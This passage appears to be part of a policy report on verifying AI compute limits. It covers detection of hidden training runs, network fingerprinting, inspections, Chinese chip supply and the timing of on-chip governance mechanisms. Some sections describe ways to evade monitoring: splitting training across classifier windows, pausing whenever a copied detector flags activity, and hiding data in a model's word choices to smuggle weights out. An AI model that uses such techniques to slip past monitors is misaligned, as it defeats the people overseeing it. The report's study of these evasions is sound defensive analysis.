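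Power readings may be better at identifying the type of work. Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used an external probe to take ten million readings a second while GPUs ran 17 language models and 25 workloads unrelated to AI. A classifier distinguished training from both inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models it had not seen. The clearest sign of training was the step that updates the weights. Gargiulo then disguised training as inference in four ways and tested a classifier on each disguise after it had learned only from the other three. It caught at least 99 per cent of the training in three of the four cases.

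Scher and Thiergart estimate that installing sensors of this kind would take one to three years, most of it spent on manufacturing. They assumed that the world had only a few million high-performance AI chips.

### Customer records and workload classifiers

Cloud companies already record which customers used which chips, for how long, and with how much power and network traffic. Ansari rates these records as usable now. They show who is renting enough compute for a large training run, but each company sees only its own customers, and the records leave out chips that owners run privately. Ansari cites a calculation that a developer could have disguised the training of BLOOM, a 2022 language model that took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 FLOP each. If the developer had spread those jobs over several companies, the companies would have had to pool their records to detect the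 training run.

Classifiers use similar data to identify what kind of computing job is running. In the test that Ansari cites, they identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs, using readings of power, network traffic and chip activity. Nobody in that test was trying to hide anything, and Ansari wrote in April 2026 that no one had systematically tested such classifiers against deliberate evasion.

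*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, June 2026) tested whether standard GPU readings can reveal training. Rahman and Tajdari ran 162 workloads on nine GPU models and recorded nine readings, such as power, temperature and memory use, once a second. Their classifier was 98.2 per cent accurate overall at detecting whether a GPU was being used for training. Over five rounds, they devised 20 families of evasion techniques and retrained the classifier to catch them.

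In the last round, the attacker could study the previous classifier. One trick was to place four seconds of training across the boundary between two five-second windows, so that neither window was mostly training. Another was to run a copy of the classifier and pause training whenever the copy put the probability of training above 30 per cent. Such tricks evaded the previous classifier up to 94 per cent of the time. The retrained classifier caught every trick included in its retraining, but only 43 to 87 per cent of the training hidden by similar tricks that were left out.

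The classifier detected training spread over several GPUs more reliably, at least 99.6 per cent of the time, because GPUs that train together exchange data in recognisable patterns. This is encouraging because any serious training run needs many GPUs, but the largest machines tested had only eight. False alarms would also be a problem at scale. The classifier wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of the half-minute windows without training. A regulator that treated each window separately would get nearly 90 false alarms per GPU per day, so it would have to look for patterns over hours or days.

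A more basic limitation is that the readings come from the GPU itself, so its owner could falsify them. A cloud company can rely on them to check its customers because it controls the machines, but an inspector in another government's data centre cannot, at least until chips can protect the readings from tampering by their owners. That protection would face the same lead times as other on-chip mechanisms. The accuracy of these classifiers against an operator who controls the hardware is still unknown.

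*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores a way around this by measuring how a GPU's response times and memory delays change when it is busy. The measurements reveal patterns of use, but Kimpson and colleagues object that such probes still run on the operator's untrusted hardware.

Scher and Thiergart suggest making up for weak technology by giving inspectors access. Inspectors would briefly see the code, watch it run, and record its power use and network traffic as a signature. Afterwards they would monitor only power and traffic from outside, and ask questions if the readings stopped matching the signature. A cheat would then have to imitate that particular workload instead of inference in general. Governments might still be able to afford the disguise. In one of their examples, training keeps chips 40 per cent busy and inference only 20 per cent,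 so disguising training as inference would take twice as many chips. They think the method could be set up in less than two years.

### Network traffic

A hidden training run is much less useful if its results cannot leave the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The proposal builds on earlier ones, including the "digital perimeters" in a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

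The gateway computes hashes, short fingerprints that change if the data change, of all the data that passes through it. The verifier keeps the hashes and the operator keeps the data. The verifier can later pick any hash, and the operator has to produce the matching data for checking in a secure facility. Optical splitters give each side its own copy of the signals, so neither has to trust a processor that the other supplied.

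Cankaya and colleagues expect that building a demonstration device would take a small team of engineers a few months. They have not yet tested the design in hardware, and it works only if inspectors can be sure that the building has no other connection to the outside.

The biggest known leak is the text the models write. An operator can hide a message in ordinary answers by slightly changing word choices, within the small differences a verifier has to tolerate. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this leaks about 0.1 bits per token. If 200,000 GPUs each wrote 2,000 tokens a second, the leak would be 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Software that makes a model give exactly the same output every time would shrink the leak, and DeepSeek has released some that supposedly slows the model only slightly.

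Scher and Thiergart propose a cruder option, a slow network link for small groups of chips, which they think would take one to two years. It requires no access to code, but it could also block models that generate images or video, because their output contains far more data than text.

### Re-running declared work

The most direct way to check a declared computation is to repeat part of it. During a training run, the operator saves the weights at intervals and records the data and settings used in between. The verifier picks some intervals at random, repeats the training steps from the saved weights and checks that the result matches the next saved copy. A match is good evidence that the declared work took place, and the verifier can then subtract the chip-hours used for that work from the total available.

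Random sampling works here for any number of records, as it does for mail-in inspections of chips. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would detect misreporting of 0.1 per cent with 96 per cent confidence. That may not be sensitive enough for a whole country or the world. If the installed base is 50 million H100 equivalents, 0.1 per cent is 50,000 of them, enough to perform 10^26 FLOP in 78 days. Catching a project a tenth of that size takes ten times as many checks. If the installed base grows 2.5-fold a year, so does the number of checks needed to catch a project of a fixed size.

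Rounding errors differ between machines, so recomputed results may not match the originals exactly. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a protocol that divides training and inference into blocks, recomputes some of them and accepts small numerical differences. The verifier can check many blocks in parallel on separate machines. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) notes that replaying saved steps takes little compute but gives a statistical guarantee, which is weaker than a cryptographic proof.

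An operator could also declare one large training run as several small ones. Scher and Thiergart propose making every run start from random weights that the verifier can reproduce, so that no run can secretly continue another. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the think tank RAND, lists another unsolved problem: detecting code and data designed specifically to pass these partial checks.

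The data centre where the checks happen may take longest to arrange. It would hold both sides' code and weights, so each side has to be confident that it will not leak them and that no supplier has built a back door into its chips. Scher and Thiergart estimate one to five years for the re-running method and one to six for a data centre that both sides trust.

### Readiness

Ansari's survey sorts 20 hardware mechanisms into four tiers. Those in the first tier are deployable now and have working prototypes or products. Those in the second are near-term and need engineering but no basic research. The third tier requires research and development, and the fourth is speculative. The lead times below come from Scher and Thiergart, except those for cloud records (Ansari) and traffic fingerprints (Cankaya and colleagues).

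| Method | What it can show | Ansari's rating | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register and chip counts | How much compute a declared site has | Inspections deployable now; registers near-term | Under 1 year |
| Power meters | Roughly how much work the chips do, and what kind | Deployable now for coarse detection; otherwise near-term | 1 to 3 years |
| Cloud customer records | Who rents how much compute | Deployable now | Already in use |
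| Workload classifiers | Whether chips are training | Deployable now with cooperative operators; otherwise near-term | Under 2 years, with temporary access to code |
| Slow network links | That a group of chips is not part of a large training run | Near-term | 1 to 2 years |
| Traffic fingerprints | That data leaving the site match declared work | Not rated | A few months for a demonstration device |
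| Re-running samples | That declared work took place | Requires R&D | 1 to 5 years, or up to 6 for a trusted data centre |

Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty would need most, such as on-chip metering, re-running of training and hardware off-switches, are among the least mature, while the ready ones mostly suit a government regulating its own companies. These ratings are one researcher's reading of the published literature. Physical inspection is an important exception, since Ansari counts it both as deployable now and as part of the core of a treaty. The gap is therefore in the technologies that would let governments manage with less access.

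Scher and Thiergart make a similar division by asking what governments could put in place quickly if they badly wanted to. They include registers, chip counts, satellite searches and shutdowns in that group. The mechanisms they say need years of advance work include FlexHEG, the trusted data centre, and chips that can run models but not usefully train them. Tracking existing chips and the chip supply chain also needs early work, as does protecting model weights from theft, since monitoring how people use a model is hopeless once copies have been stolen.

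They assume political will comparable to the US response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, but on a global scale, and say they have low confidence in most of their estimates. Without that commitment, even the "under one year" entries could take much longer.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle detect large violations without the others. Three are technical: security features in the chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and espionage. These need relatively little preparation, but their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues expected that operators could get round the technical layers until research had progressed substantially. The 2026 experiments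 are part of that progress, and the power measurement study, which Baker co-wrote, suggests that power meters alone will not be enough for the sensor layer to work.

### Inspection rights, secrecy and staff

All of these methods need permission to enter or connect equipment, and getting permission can take longer than building the equipment. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty is a useful precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating in November 1981, broke off for more than a year, and signed the treaty on 8 December 1987. The US government set up an inspection agency in January 1988, the treaty took effect on 1 June, and inspections began on 1 July. By the end of August, American teams had checked missile numbers at more than a hundred sites in the Soviet Union and allied countries.

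Each side also stationed up to 30 inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile plants. The Americans wanted to look inside containers leaving the Soviet plant at Votkinsk with an imaging machine, but it did not come into use until early 1990. The agreement took six years to negotiate, the first inspections began seven months later, and the most advanced equipment came into use more than a year and a half after that. AI inspections could follow the same order, but they would be harder because AI chips are much smaller than missiles and would stay in daily use rather than be destroyed.

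Secrecy is a bigger obstacle to verifying AI than it was to counting missiles. Re-running a computation exposes the code, data and weights, which Scher and Thiergart think governments might one day guard as closely as the locations of their nuclear weapons. They suggest that inspectors who see code could live on site for a time, with restricted contact with home. If AI were advancing quickly, what the inspectors had learned might be out of date within months. Scher and Thiergart also advise governments not to put AI chips in sensitive military facilities, where inspections would be hardest to agree on.

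Fingerprinting a data centre's network traffic or metering its power reveals much less than an inspector's visit, so a government worried about secrets has good reason to prefer those methods. But they are less mature, so verification is likely to take longer the more secrecy a government insists on.

The number of inspectors needed depends on the size of the smallest site they have to visit. The 60 or so largest sites would need about 1,800 people if each had a resident team of 30, as at Votkinsk. But those sites hold only 27 per cent of deployed AI compute. If the rest were in sites with 5,000 H100 equivalents each, there would be more than 6,000 such sites. That is far too many for resident teams, so inspectors would have to rely on cameras and random visits.

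That number would grow even if nobody bought another chip. If a rule exempts sites with fewer than 5,000 chips and algorithmic efficiency triples every year, the cutoff would have to fall to about 560 chips within two years to keep exempt sites from doing a training run that takes 5,000 chips today.

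## How long will chip supply stay concentrated enough for mandates to work?

Chip supply will probably stay concentrated enough until about 2030 for an American mandate to cover more than nine-tenths of new AI compute. Chinese companies, which can ignore such a mandate, now produce roughly 4 per cent of that compute. Shortages of memory and advanced equipment should hold them back for several more years. But 4 per cent is still a lot of compute, and a mandate that China rejects already misses too much for some purposes.

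### Where the supply chain is narrow

The main designers of AI chips are Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, all American companies. TSMC makes nearly all of their chips, and Ansari names only two other makers of the most advanced logic chips as of 2023, Samsung and Intel. All three manufacturers depend on ASML's lithography machines. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

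CNAS names Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan as the partners Washington would need most for a mandate on all of these chips. If one designer refused to add the mechanism, TSMC could refuse to make that designer's chips.

But buyers can still deceive suppliers. McGuire writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025) that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million pieces of silicon for Huawei's Ascend AI chips in 2023 and 2024. Huawei had ordered them through a shell company.

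Ansari argues that this concentration sets a deadline for every on-chip mechanism. The leverage erodes by about 2032 in a pessimistic scenario and by about 2036 in an optimistic one. Ansari's own lead time of 5.5 to 8 years, counted from April 2026, ends between late 2031 and spring 2034, mostly after the earlier deadline. Neither scenario is based on a production forecast, and the 2032 date also allows for progress in low-communication training.

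### Chinese production in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are much slower, so they amount to 880,000 H100 equivalents, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million. Epoch AI attributes about 80 per cent of China's domestic AI compute production to Huawei, which implies a Chinese total of about 1.1 million. If the world adds 30 million H100 equivalents in 2026, as recent growth suggests, China's share would be just under 4 per cent.

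Huawei's current flagship, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as an H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022. Huawei compensates by connecting more chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimated that matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s might take 300,000 of Huawei's previous model, the Ascend 910C. A cluster that size would be easier for inspectors to find than the equivalent B200 cluster.

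On paper the 950 is slower than the 910C. The likely reason is manufacturing yield, the share of chips that work. If defects are scattered at random with density *δ*, a piece of silicon with area *A* has none with probability

*e*^(−*δA*).

Epoch AI assumes that 70 per cent of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone chips work. At the same defect density, 18 per cent of the 665-square-millimetre pieces in the 910C would work, compared with 35 per cent of the 400-square-millimetre pieces in the 950. Using smaller pieces nearly doubles the working silicon from each wafer but makes the chip slower. *How Far Behind Is China in the AI Race?* reports that Huawei's yields rose from 20 to 40 per cent by early 2025 and that its target is 60. Huawei does not publish its yields, so these figures are weak evidence.

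Memory is the tighter limit for now. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before US restrictions took effect, and Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of this year's 1.5 million Huawei chips use Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 use slower memory, and the remaining 510,000 use stockpiled or smuggled HBM.

CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is expanding quickly. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable HBM, counting only Huawei's Chinese supply, will shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory will grow from 2.7-fold to 9-fold. Multiplying the two gives Nvidia an advantage in total compute of about 200-fold in 2026 and 100-fold in 2028.

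Huawei has since brought its schedule forward. It now plans to launch the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), in the state-run *Global Times*, notes that the 960DT is three quarters ahead of its original date. *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the 960PR will be twice as fast as expected on 4-bit numbers.

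Launching chips earlier narrows the gap per chip but does not produce more memory. Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026) reports that Huawei admitted supply cannot keep up with demand. Chinese manufacturers raised AI chip prices by up to 50 per cent in two months as memory became more expensive, according to CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026).

### Forecasts of when China catches up

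Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in 2025 that China was "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking. McGuire rejects this claim in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, and most published estimates are much closer to his view. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites a forecast from the Institute for Progress. Caixin's *Huawei Targets 1.4-Nanometer Chip Performance by 2031 With New Design Architecture* (2026) reports Huawei's own long-range forecast.

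| Forecaster | Date | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Haydn Belfield, quoted by Ansari | 2025 | Chinese self-sufficiency is "years if not decades away", on most assessments |
| McGuire | December 2025 | Huawei's compute output falls from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027, even on generous assumptions |
| Ansari | April 2026 | Manufacturing leverage erodes between about 2032 and 2036 |
| Huawei, reported by Caixin | May 2026 | Its chips match the performance of leading 1.4-nanometre chips by 2031 |
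| Institute for Progress, cited by Feith | 2026 | Huawei makes 1–2% as much AI compute as the United States in 2026 |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | Huawei stays near 1% of Nvidia's output through 2028 if it uses only Chinese HBM |

Forecasters have a poor record of predicting how many AI chips China will make. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department said China would make 200,000 that year. McGuire's generous scenario assumed 800,000, double the highest public estimate, and Epoch AI now thinks Huawei did make about 800,000. Much of that production used Taiwanese silicon and Korean memory, so the total is weaker evidence of what Chinese factories can make alone.

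Huawei's 2031 target depends on LogicFolding, which stacks layers of circuitry to fit more transistors into the same area. Huawei's first AI chip to use it is due in 2030. Chris Miller, who wrote the history *Chip War*, said in The Daily Upside's *Huawei’s Chip Plans*, "We shouldn't believe it until we see it." The technique could still weaken ASML's hold, because US export controls don't cover most of the machines that bond the layers. Besi, a Dutch maker of these machines, got 45 per cent of its sales from China by the end of 2025, up from 27 per cent in the first half of that year.

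In Epoch AI's optimistic case for Chinese memory, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030, which is 12 to 18 per cent of Nvidia's expected output in 2028. If Nvidia doubled its output between 2028 and 2030, Huawei would make 6 to 9 per cent as much as Nvidia in 2030. Manufacturing would still be concentrated then, so Ansari's date of 2032 looks like a reasonable early estimate of when mandates would lose their leverage.

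The absolute quantities are less reassuring. Under Sastry and colleagues' assumptions, the chips Huawei makes in 2026 could perform 10^26 FLOP in under five days. In the optimistic case, its 2030 output would approach all the AI compute sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

A treaty on training therefore already needs China's agreement, whatever happens to market shares. If China agreed, concentration would help again, because a few Chinese firms design the chips and even fewer make the silicon and memory. Ansari's deadline matters mainly for mandates that other governments try to impose on China.

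### Do controls speed up the shift to Chinese chips?

Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairs, says export controls forced the company to build a domestic supply chain (Forrester, *Huawei Connect 2025*). Before the controls, Nvidia had 90 per cent of China's AI chip market (Epoch AI, *Why China Isn't About to Leap Ahead of the West on Compute*). Xu now claims that Huawei's Ascend chips outsell Nvidia's there (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026).

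The shift could spread beyond China. CNAS warned in 2024 that blanket controls encourage foreign firms to drop American suppliers, which later reduces American leverage. The Straits Times reported in *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) that the company is exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt.

Better software for Huawei's chips may be the most important way that chip supply becomes less concentrated. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. If Chinese developers have to keep using Ascend, Huawei will find and fix more of the software faults.

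Others argue that China would want its own chips even without US controls. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, and Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in 2018, four years before the first US rule on AI chips. Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that China is trying to localise nearly every major part of the supply chain. Janet Egan of CNAS calls it an "illusion" that selling chips can keep China inside the American technology ecosystem.

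The history supports this reply on Beijing's aims, but Nvidia's old market share suggests that Chinese customers needed pressure to switch to domestic chips. For the next few years, losing customers matters less than it seems to, because Huawei already has more demand than it can meet, and a buyer who leaves Nvidia over a tracking rule will mostly have to wait for Huawei chips. These losses will matter more as Chinese memory production grows and Huawei can fill more orders.

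How long supply stays concentrated also depends on what export controls cover. Limits on finished chips send customers to Huawei, while limits on lithography machines and memory restrict what Huawei can make for them. Only the limits on machines and memory clearly prolong the concentration that on-chip mandates depend on.

### The back-door dispute

Tracking could also drive buyers away by making them distrust the chips, as the Chinese regulator's questions to Nvidia in July 2025 suggest. About two weeks after Washington agreed to license the H20 again, the regulator asked Nvidia about back doors (hidden ways for an outsider to gain access or control) but published no evidence that the chip had one. Nvidia said that its chips should not have back doors or kill switches.

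No law required tracking at the time, so a proposal alone had given Beijing grounds for the accusation. CNAS argues that good on-chip mechanisms need no back doors, and contrasts them with the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government encryption chip with built-in access for officials.

This defence works better for location checks than for operating licences, because whoever issues the licences can disable the chip, even if the manufacturer is open about it. Ansari considers remote disablement politically speculative for this reason. Designers could require several governments to approve a shutdown, but nobody has worked this out in detail.

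Beijing may have had other motives. McGuire thinks its refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips. The later weak demand for the H200 counts against this, unless Beijing was holding out for Blackwell. Protecting Huawei's home market would explain both. The dispute is therefore poor evidence that China would accept American chips that had no tracking.

### Cloud companies' own chips

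Epoch AI found that Google held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of its own TPU chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* also tracks Amazon's Trainium chips. Microsoft and Meta have also designed their own chips.

These chips complicate the engineering more than they weaken legal leverage. Their designers are American and rely heavily on TSMC and the same memory suppliers, so a mandate can cover them. But each designer has its own firmware, release schedule and network. Google connects up to 9,216 TPUs in one system, while Nvidia's current racks connect 72 GPUs, so a limit on connections would need a different design for each. The slowest designer could delay full coverage by a year or more.

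A shared security component would reduce the duplication. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have jointly developed one called Caliptra, which Ansari mentions as a possible basis for governance hardware.

### Which measures need concentrated supply

| Measure | Needs concentrated supply? | Effect of a large Chinese supply |
|---|---|---|
| Metering, licences and off-switches built into chips | Yes, until enough chips carry them | China has to require them too |
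| Export limits on chips | Yes | Buyers can switch to Chinese chips |
| Limits on chipmaking equipment and memory | Yes, among the makers of those products | Little, until China can make its own |
| Location verification against smuggling | Only among makers of the restricted chips | Still works on American chips, but stopping them matters less |
| Chip registers | Partly, because a few factories are easier to track | Inspectors need records from Chinese factories |
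| Chip counts, power meters and re-running of declared work | No | Inspectors need access to Chinese data centres |
| Legal compute thresholds and cloud records | No | Little within a regulator's own territory |

Data-centre methods still need some adjustment for different chips. An inspector can count Ascend chips as easily as Nvidia's, but a verifier would probably need a trusted stock of each major type, including Chinese ones, to re-run computations without large rounding differences.

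## Do the timelines meet, and can better design close the gap?

Governments could introduce most measures that work with existing chips before the assumptions behind those measures fail. A FLOP cap built into new chips would be out of date before the first chip shipped. It is less clear whether on-chip attestation and licensing could arrive in time. If governments mandated them now, these features could cover most of the world's AI compute by 2032 or 2033, about when chip supply may stop being concentrated enough for a mandate to work.

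### Lead times against assumptions

The dates below assume that governments decide on each measure in December 2026. New circuits then reach customers in late 2029 and take another two and a half to three and a half years to cover 90 per cent of AI compute. The failure dates are much rougher than the build times, because they depend on how AI research goes.

| Measure | Earliest useful deployment | Wide coverage | Assumption most likely to fail first | When |
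|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export limit on chip specifications | Early 2027 | At once for new sales, never for chips already sold | The specification tracks usefulness for AI | Within about four months, on Nvidia's record |
| Legal compute threshold | In force in the EU | In force in the EU | A model below the threshold cannot do much | Failing now |
| Location verification | Late 2027 | About 2028, without many older chips | Few firms make chips worth smuggling | After about 2032 |
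| Firmware-only licence | Late 2027 at best | 2028, for Nvidia's recent chips | Attackers cannot defeat it on thousands of chips | At once against a state; unknown for smugglers |
| Chip register and counts | Late 2027 | About 2029, for declared sites | Sites below the size cutoff are harmless | Within two years, unless the cutoff falls |
| Slow links around groups of chips | Late 2027 to late 2028 | Depends on access to thousands of sites | Training and inference need different connections | Weakening now |
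| Re-running declared work | Late 2027 to 2032 | Depends on a data centre both sides trust | The compute that checks miss is too little to matter | Gets harder to meet every year |
| Attestation or licences in new chips | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 to mid-2033 | Few firms and countries make the chips | 2032 to 2036, on Ansari's dates |
| Connection limit in new chips | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 to mid-2033 | Frontier training needs one large cluster | Weakening now |
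| FLOP cap fixed in new chips | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 to mid-2033 | A given capability needs a known amount of compute | Failing now |

Every year of indecision moves the deployment and coverage dates back by a year and leaves the failure dates where they are.

The last three measures need the same new chips on the same schedule, so they differ in how long their assumptions last. On Ansari's dates, attestation would be useful at full coverage for between zero and about three and a half years. That estimate is a little too pessimistic, because chips that already carry the mechanism keep it after other suppliers catch up, so coverage would decline gradually as buyers switched.

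Export limits go out of date fastest. A government can reissue them in weeks, although the United States has usually taken a year or more.

### Six per cent of the chips, 81 times the training runs

Suppose every new AI chip carries a governance mechanism from year zero, the installed base doubles every year, and nobody retires an old chip. After four years, chips without the mechanism make up 1/2⁴ of the total, or about 6 per cent, and the regulator can report 94 per cent coverage.

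Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. After four years, the same chips could support 3⁴ = 81 times as many training runs at that capability. A run that once needed 20,000 H100s for 195 days would need only 247 of them for the same period. A regulator who had found 98 per cent of a hidden stock of 20,000 chips would have missed 400, more than enough for that run.

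In general, the number of runs that the old chips can support, relative to year zero, is

*r* × *g*^*t*,

where *r* is the fraction of old chips still running, *g* is the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency and *t* is the number of years. The growth of the installed base does not appear in this formula, so it affects only the coverage figure.

| Case, after four years | Old chips' share of compute | Training runs they can support, relative to year zero |
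|---|---|---|
| Base doubles yearly, *g* = 3, no retirement | 6% | 81 times |
| Base doubles every two years | 25% | 81 times |
| Base doubles every nine months | 2.5% | 81 times |
| *g* = 2.1 | 6% | 19 times |
| *g* = 6 | 6% | 1,300 times |
| Every chip retires at six years old | 5% | 62 times |
| Owners scrap half the remaining old chips each year | 0.4% | 5 times |
| Every chip retires at three years old | 0 | 0 |

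Each row after the first changes one number. Retiring chips at the ordinary rate barely helps. To keep the number of possible runs from rising, owners would have to scrap a fraction 1 − 1/*g* of the old chips every year, which is two-thirds at *g* = 3. Only a buy-back or a legal ban would do that, and people hiding chips would ignore both.

A government that wants to keep everyone below a fixed level of capability should worry about the 81 per cent figure. One that wants to oversee the frontier can take more comfort from the 6 per cent figure, because better methods help governed chips just as much as old ones. Someone who gathered every old chip in the world would still have only a fifteenth of the compute on governed chips.

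The wait before year zero makes the problem worse. If the mechanism takes three years to build, the stock of chips without it grows eightfold in the meantime. Seven years after the decision, those chips could support 8 × 3⁷, or about 17,500, times as many runs as the whole installed base could on the day of the decision. Most of the problem therefore has nothing to do with turnover. A mechanism that took one year to build would leave a quarter as many old chips. *g* can't be assumed to stay constant for seven years, but a lower value would not make the fixed-capability goal achievable. At *g* = 2.1, the multiple is still about 1,400.

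### Is it too late for new chips?

An August 2026 report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, cites statements from the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic that put full automation of AI research at 2028. It also cites a simple forecast by METR in which AI can do more than 99 per cent of AI research tasks by 2032. Even the first chips with new circuits would come too late for the 2028 date, but coverage would be nearly complete by about 2032.

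This is a strong argument against relying on new chips, but a weaker one against building them, because automated researchers run on chips. A government that could meter or license those chips might have more influence over AI research after automation than before it, assuming it was still in control of events. The argument also doesn't apply to inspections, location checks or firmware.

CNAS would install the hardware first and settle the rules later. A decision in 2033 would then take effect after a software update rather than after another five years. To get chip companies to pay for the work, CNAS suggests "advance export market commitments". The US government would promise firms access to foreign markets, for instance by not extending export controls to new countries, if they built in specified features.

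I think installing early is right in principle, but the proposed incentive looks unreliable. Chip companies have watched the US government reverse its policy on H20 exports, so they have less reason to trust a promise of future market access than they did in 2024.

Some technical decisions also can't be postponed. Designers have to decide now what the chip can measure, because no update can add a missing sensor. Ansari notes that cryptography built into hardware can't easily be changed either. If attackers break it, the chip has to be replaced. That risk was remote when CNAS wrote, but less so after the warnings about encryption in early December 2026.

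Others prefer to introduce partial measures in stages. CNAS itself proposes moving in steps from firmware to tamper-proof chips. Ansari suggests using existing performance counters for domestic rules, where cloud companies cooperate, and enclosed guarantee processors for treaties. Scher and Thiergart would use inspectors in the meantime.

Deploying in stages fits the timelines best, and each stage is useful on its own. The danger is that governments might stop after the first stage. Ansari warns that policies that don't account for attackers can create a false sense of security and delay stronger policies. Work on FlexHEG had already stalled by early 2026 for lack of money.

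### Is compute the wrong target?

Some critics think all this effort is aimed at the wrong target. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites an experiment in which researchers removed a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it on as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. Any chip-based limit that caught this would also catch nearly everything else. Ansari cites one critic who calls the EU's threshold "structurally obsolete", and another who shows that models far below such thresholds can pose serious safety risks.

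The alternatives are to regulate capabilities or to regulate developers. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a form of capability regulation on 30 November 2026. The companies would agree on shared limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and each would have to prove its safeguards before crossing the next threshold. These thresholds would stay useful much longer than a FLOP count because they are tied to what people are worried about.

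But a capability test can only be run on a model that already exists, so it can't prevent the training run that produces a dangerous one. Scher and Thiergart also point out that when one government tests another's model, it must be sure it has the model the other side actually uses, and that the science of evaluation is still at an early stage.

Regulating developers works only if the regulator can find them. The few companies at the frontier, which pose most of the risk today, are easy to find, but a secret project is not, and chips are still one of the few physical traces it leaves. So the critics are right that compute is a poor way to define danger, but they are wrong to reject it as a way to find developers. Neither approach does much to prevent the $0.20 attack once a model's weights are public.

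### Rules that someone can update

The obvious alternative to a fixed FLOP cap is one that can be changed. Both the CNAS security module and FlexHEG would allow this, so a new rule or a patch could reach every compliant chip that can receive updates.

The drawback is that whoever controls the updates controls the chips. They could use the same channel that lowers a threshold to cut off a political opponent, a foreign rival or a competitor of a well-connected company. Ansari relays warnings that corrupt or oppressive officials could misuse even a chip registry, which is a much weaker tool. Countries that import their chips have the most to fear, because they would depend on an American promise not to switch the chips off.

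Requiring several governments to approve each update reduces this danger but slows good updates. Suppose five governments decide independently, and each has an 80 per cent chance of approving a needed update and a 20 per cent chance of approving an abusive one (these figures are invented). If all five must agree, an abusive update passes 0.03 per cent of the time, but a needed one passes only 33 per cent. If a simple majority is enough, a needed update passes 94 per cent of the time and an abusive one about 6 per cent. Real governments vote in blocs, so a majority rule would be riskier than this calculation implies.

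Designers could narrow the choice by limiting what an update can do. For example, the hardware might accept a new threshold within a fixed range but have no instruction for shutting down one named customer. These limits would be permanent, so designers would have to get the range right years ahead. I would still accept that drawback for chips sold abroad, because the mechanism would cover none of them if foreign buyers refused it.

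### Thresholds with a scheduled review

Laws are easier to change than chips, but someone still has to change them. Ansari notes that the AI Act lets the Commission update its threshold but gives no formula for doing so, and cites a proposal to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and review it periodically. Scheduled reviews would at least make inaction visible, though they would guarantee only a discussion of the threshold and would give companies a fixed occasion to lobby.

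A stronger version is a threshold that expires unless the regulator renews it. Anyone who wants to keep the old threshold would then have to justify it, but a stalled legislature could leave no rule at all.

An automatic formula avoids the politics, but it would soon lower the threshold too far. If a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP were cut to a third each year to keep up with algorithmic efficiency, it would reach 10²³ in 4.2 years and cover many ordinary models. Ansari cites research warning that lowering metering thresholds far enough to catch miniature systems would disrupt many harmless academic and business uses. An automatic schedule can therefore keep a threshold accurate for a few years, after which the regulator needs another way to decide which models to cover.

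### Measures that do not count FLOP

Location checks, chip counts and slow links between groups of chips still work when the same amount of training produces a better model. But they are intrusive and imprecise, and even with them, the number of chips a regulator can safely miss keeps falling.

IFP proposes a different kind of rule for AI research done by AI. The government would specify which research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, incentives would encourage it to shift chips and staff to serving customers or making AI research safer. Such a rule would stay relevant as AI advances because it applies only if the danger appears.

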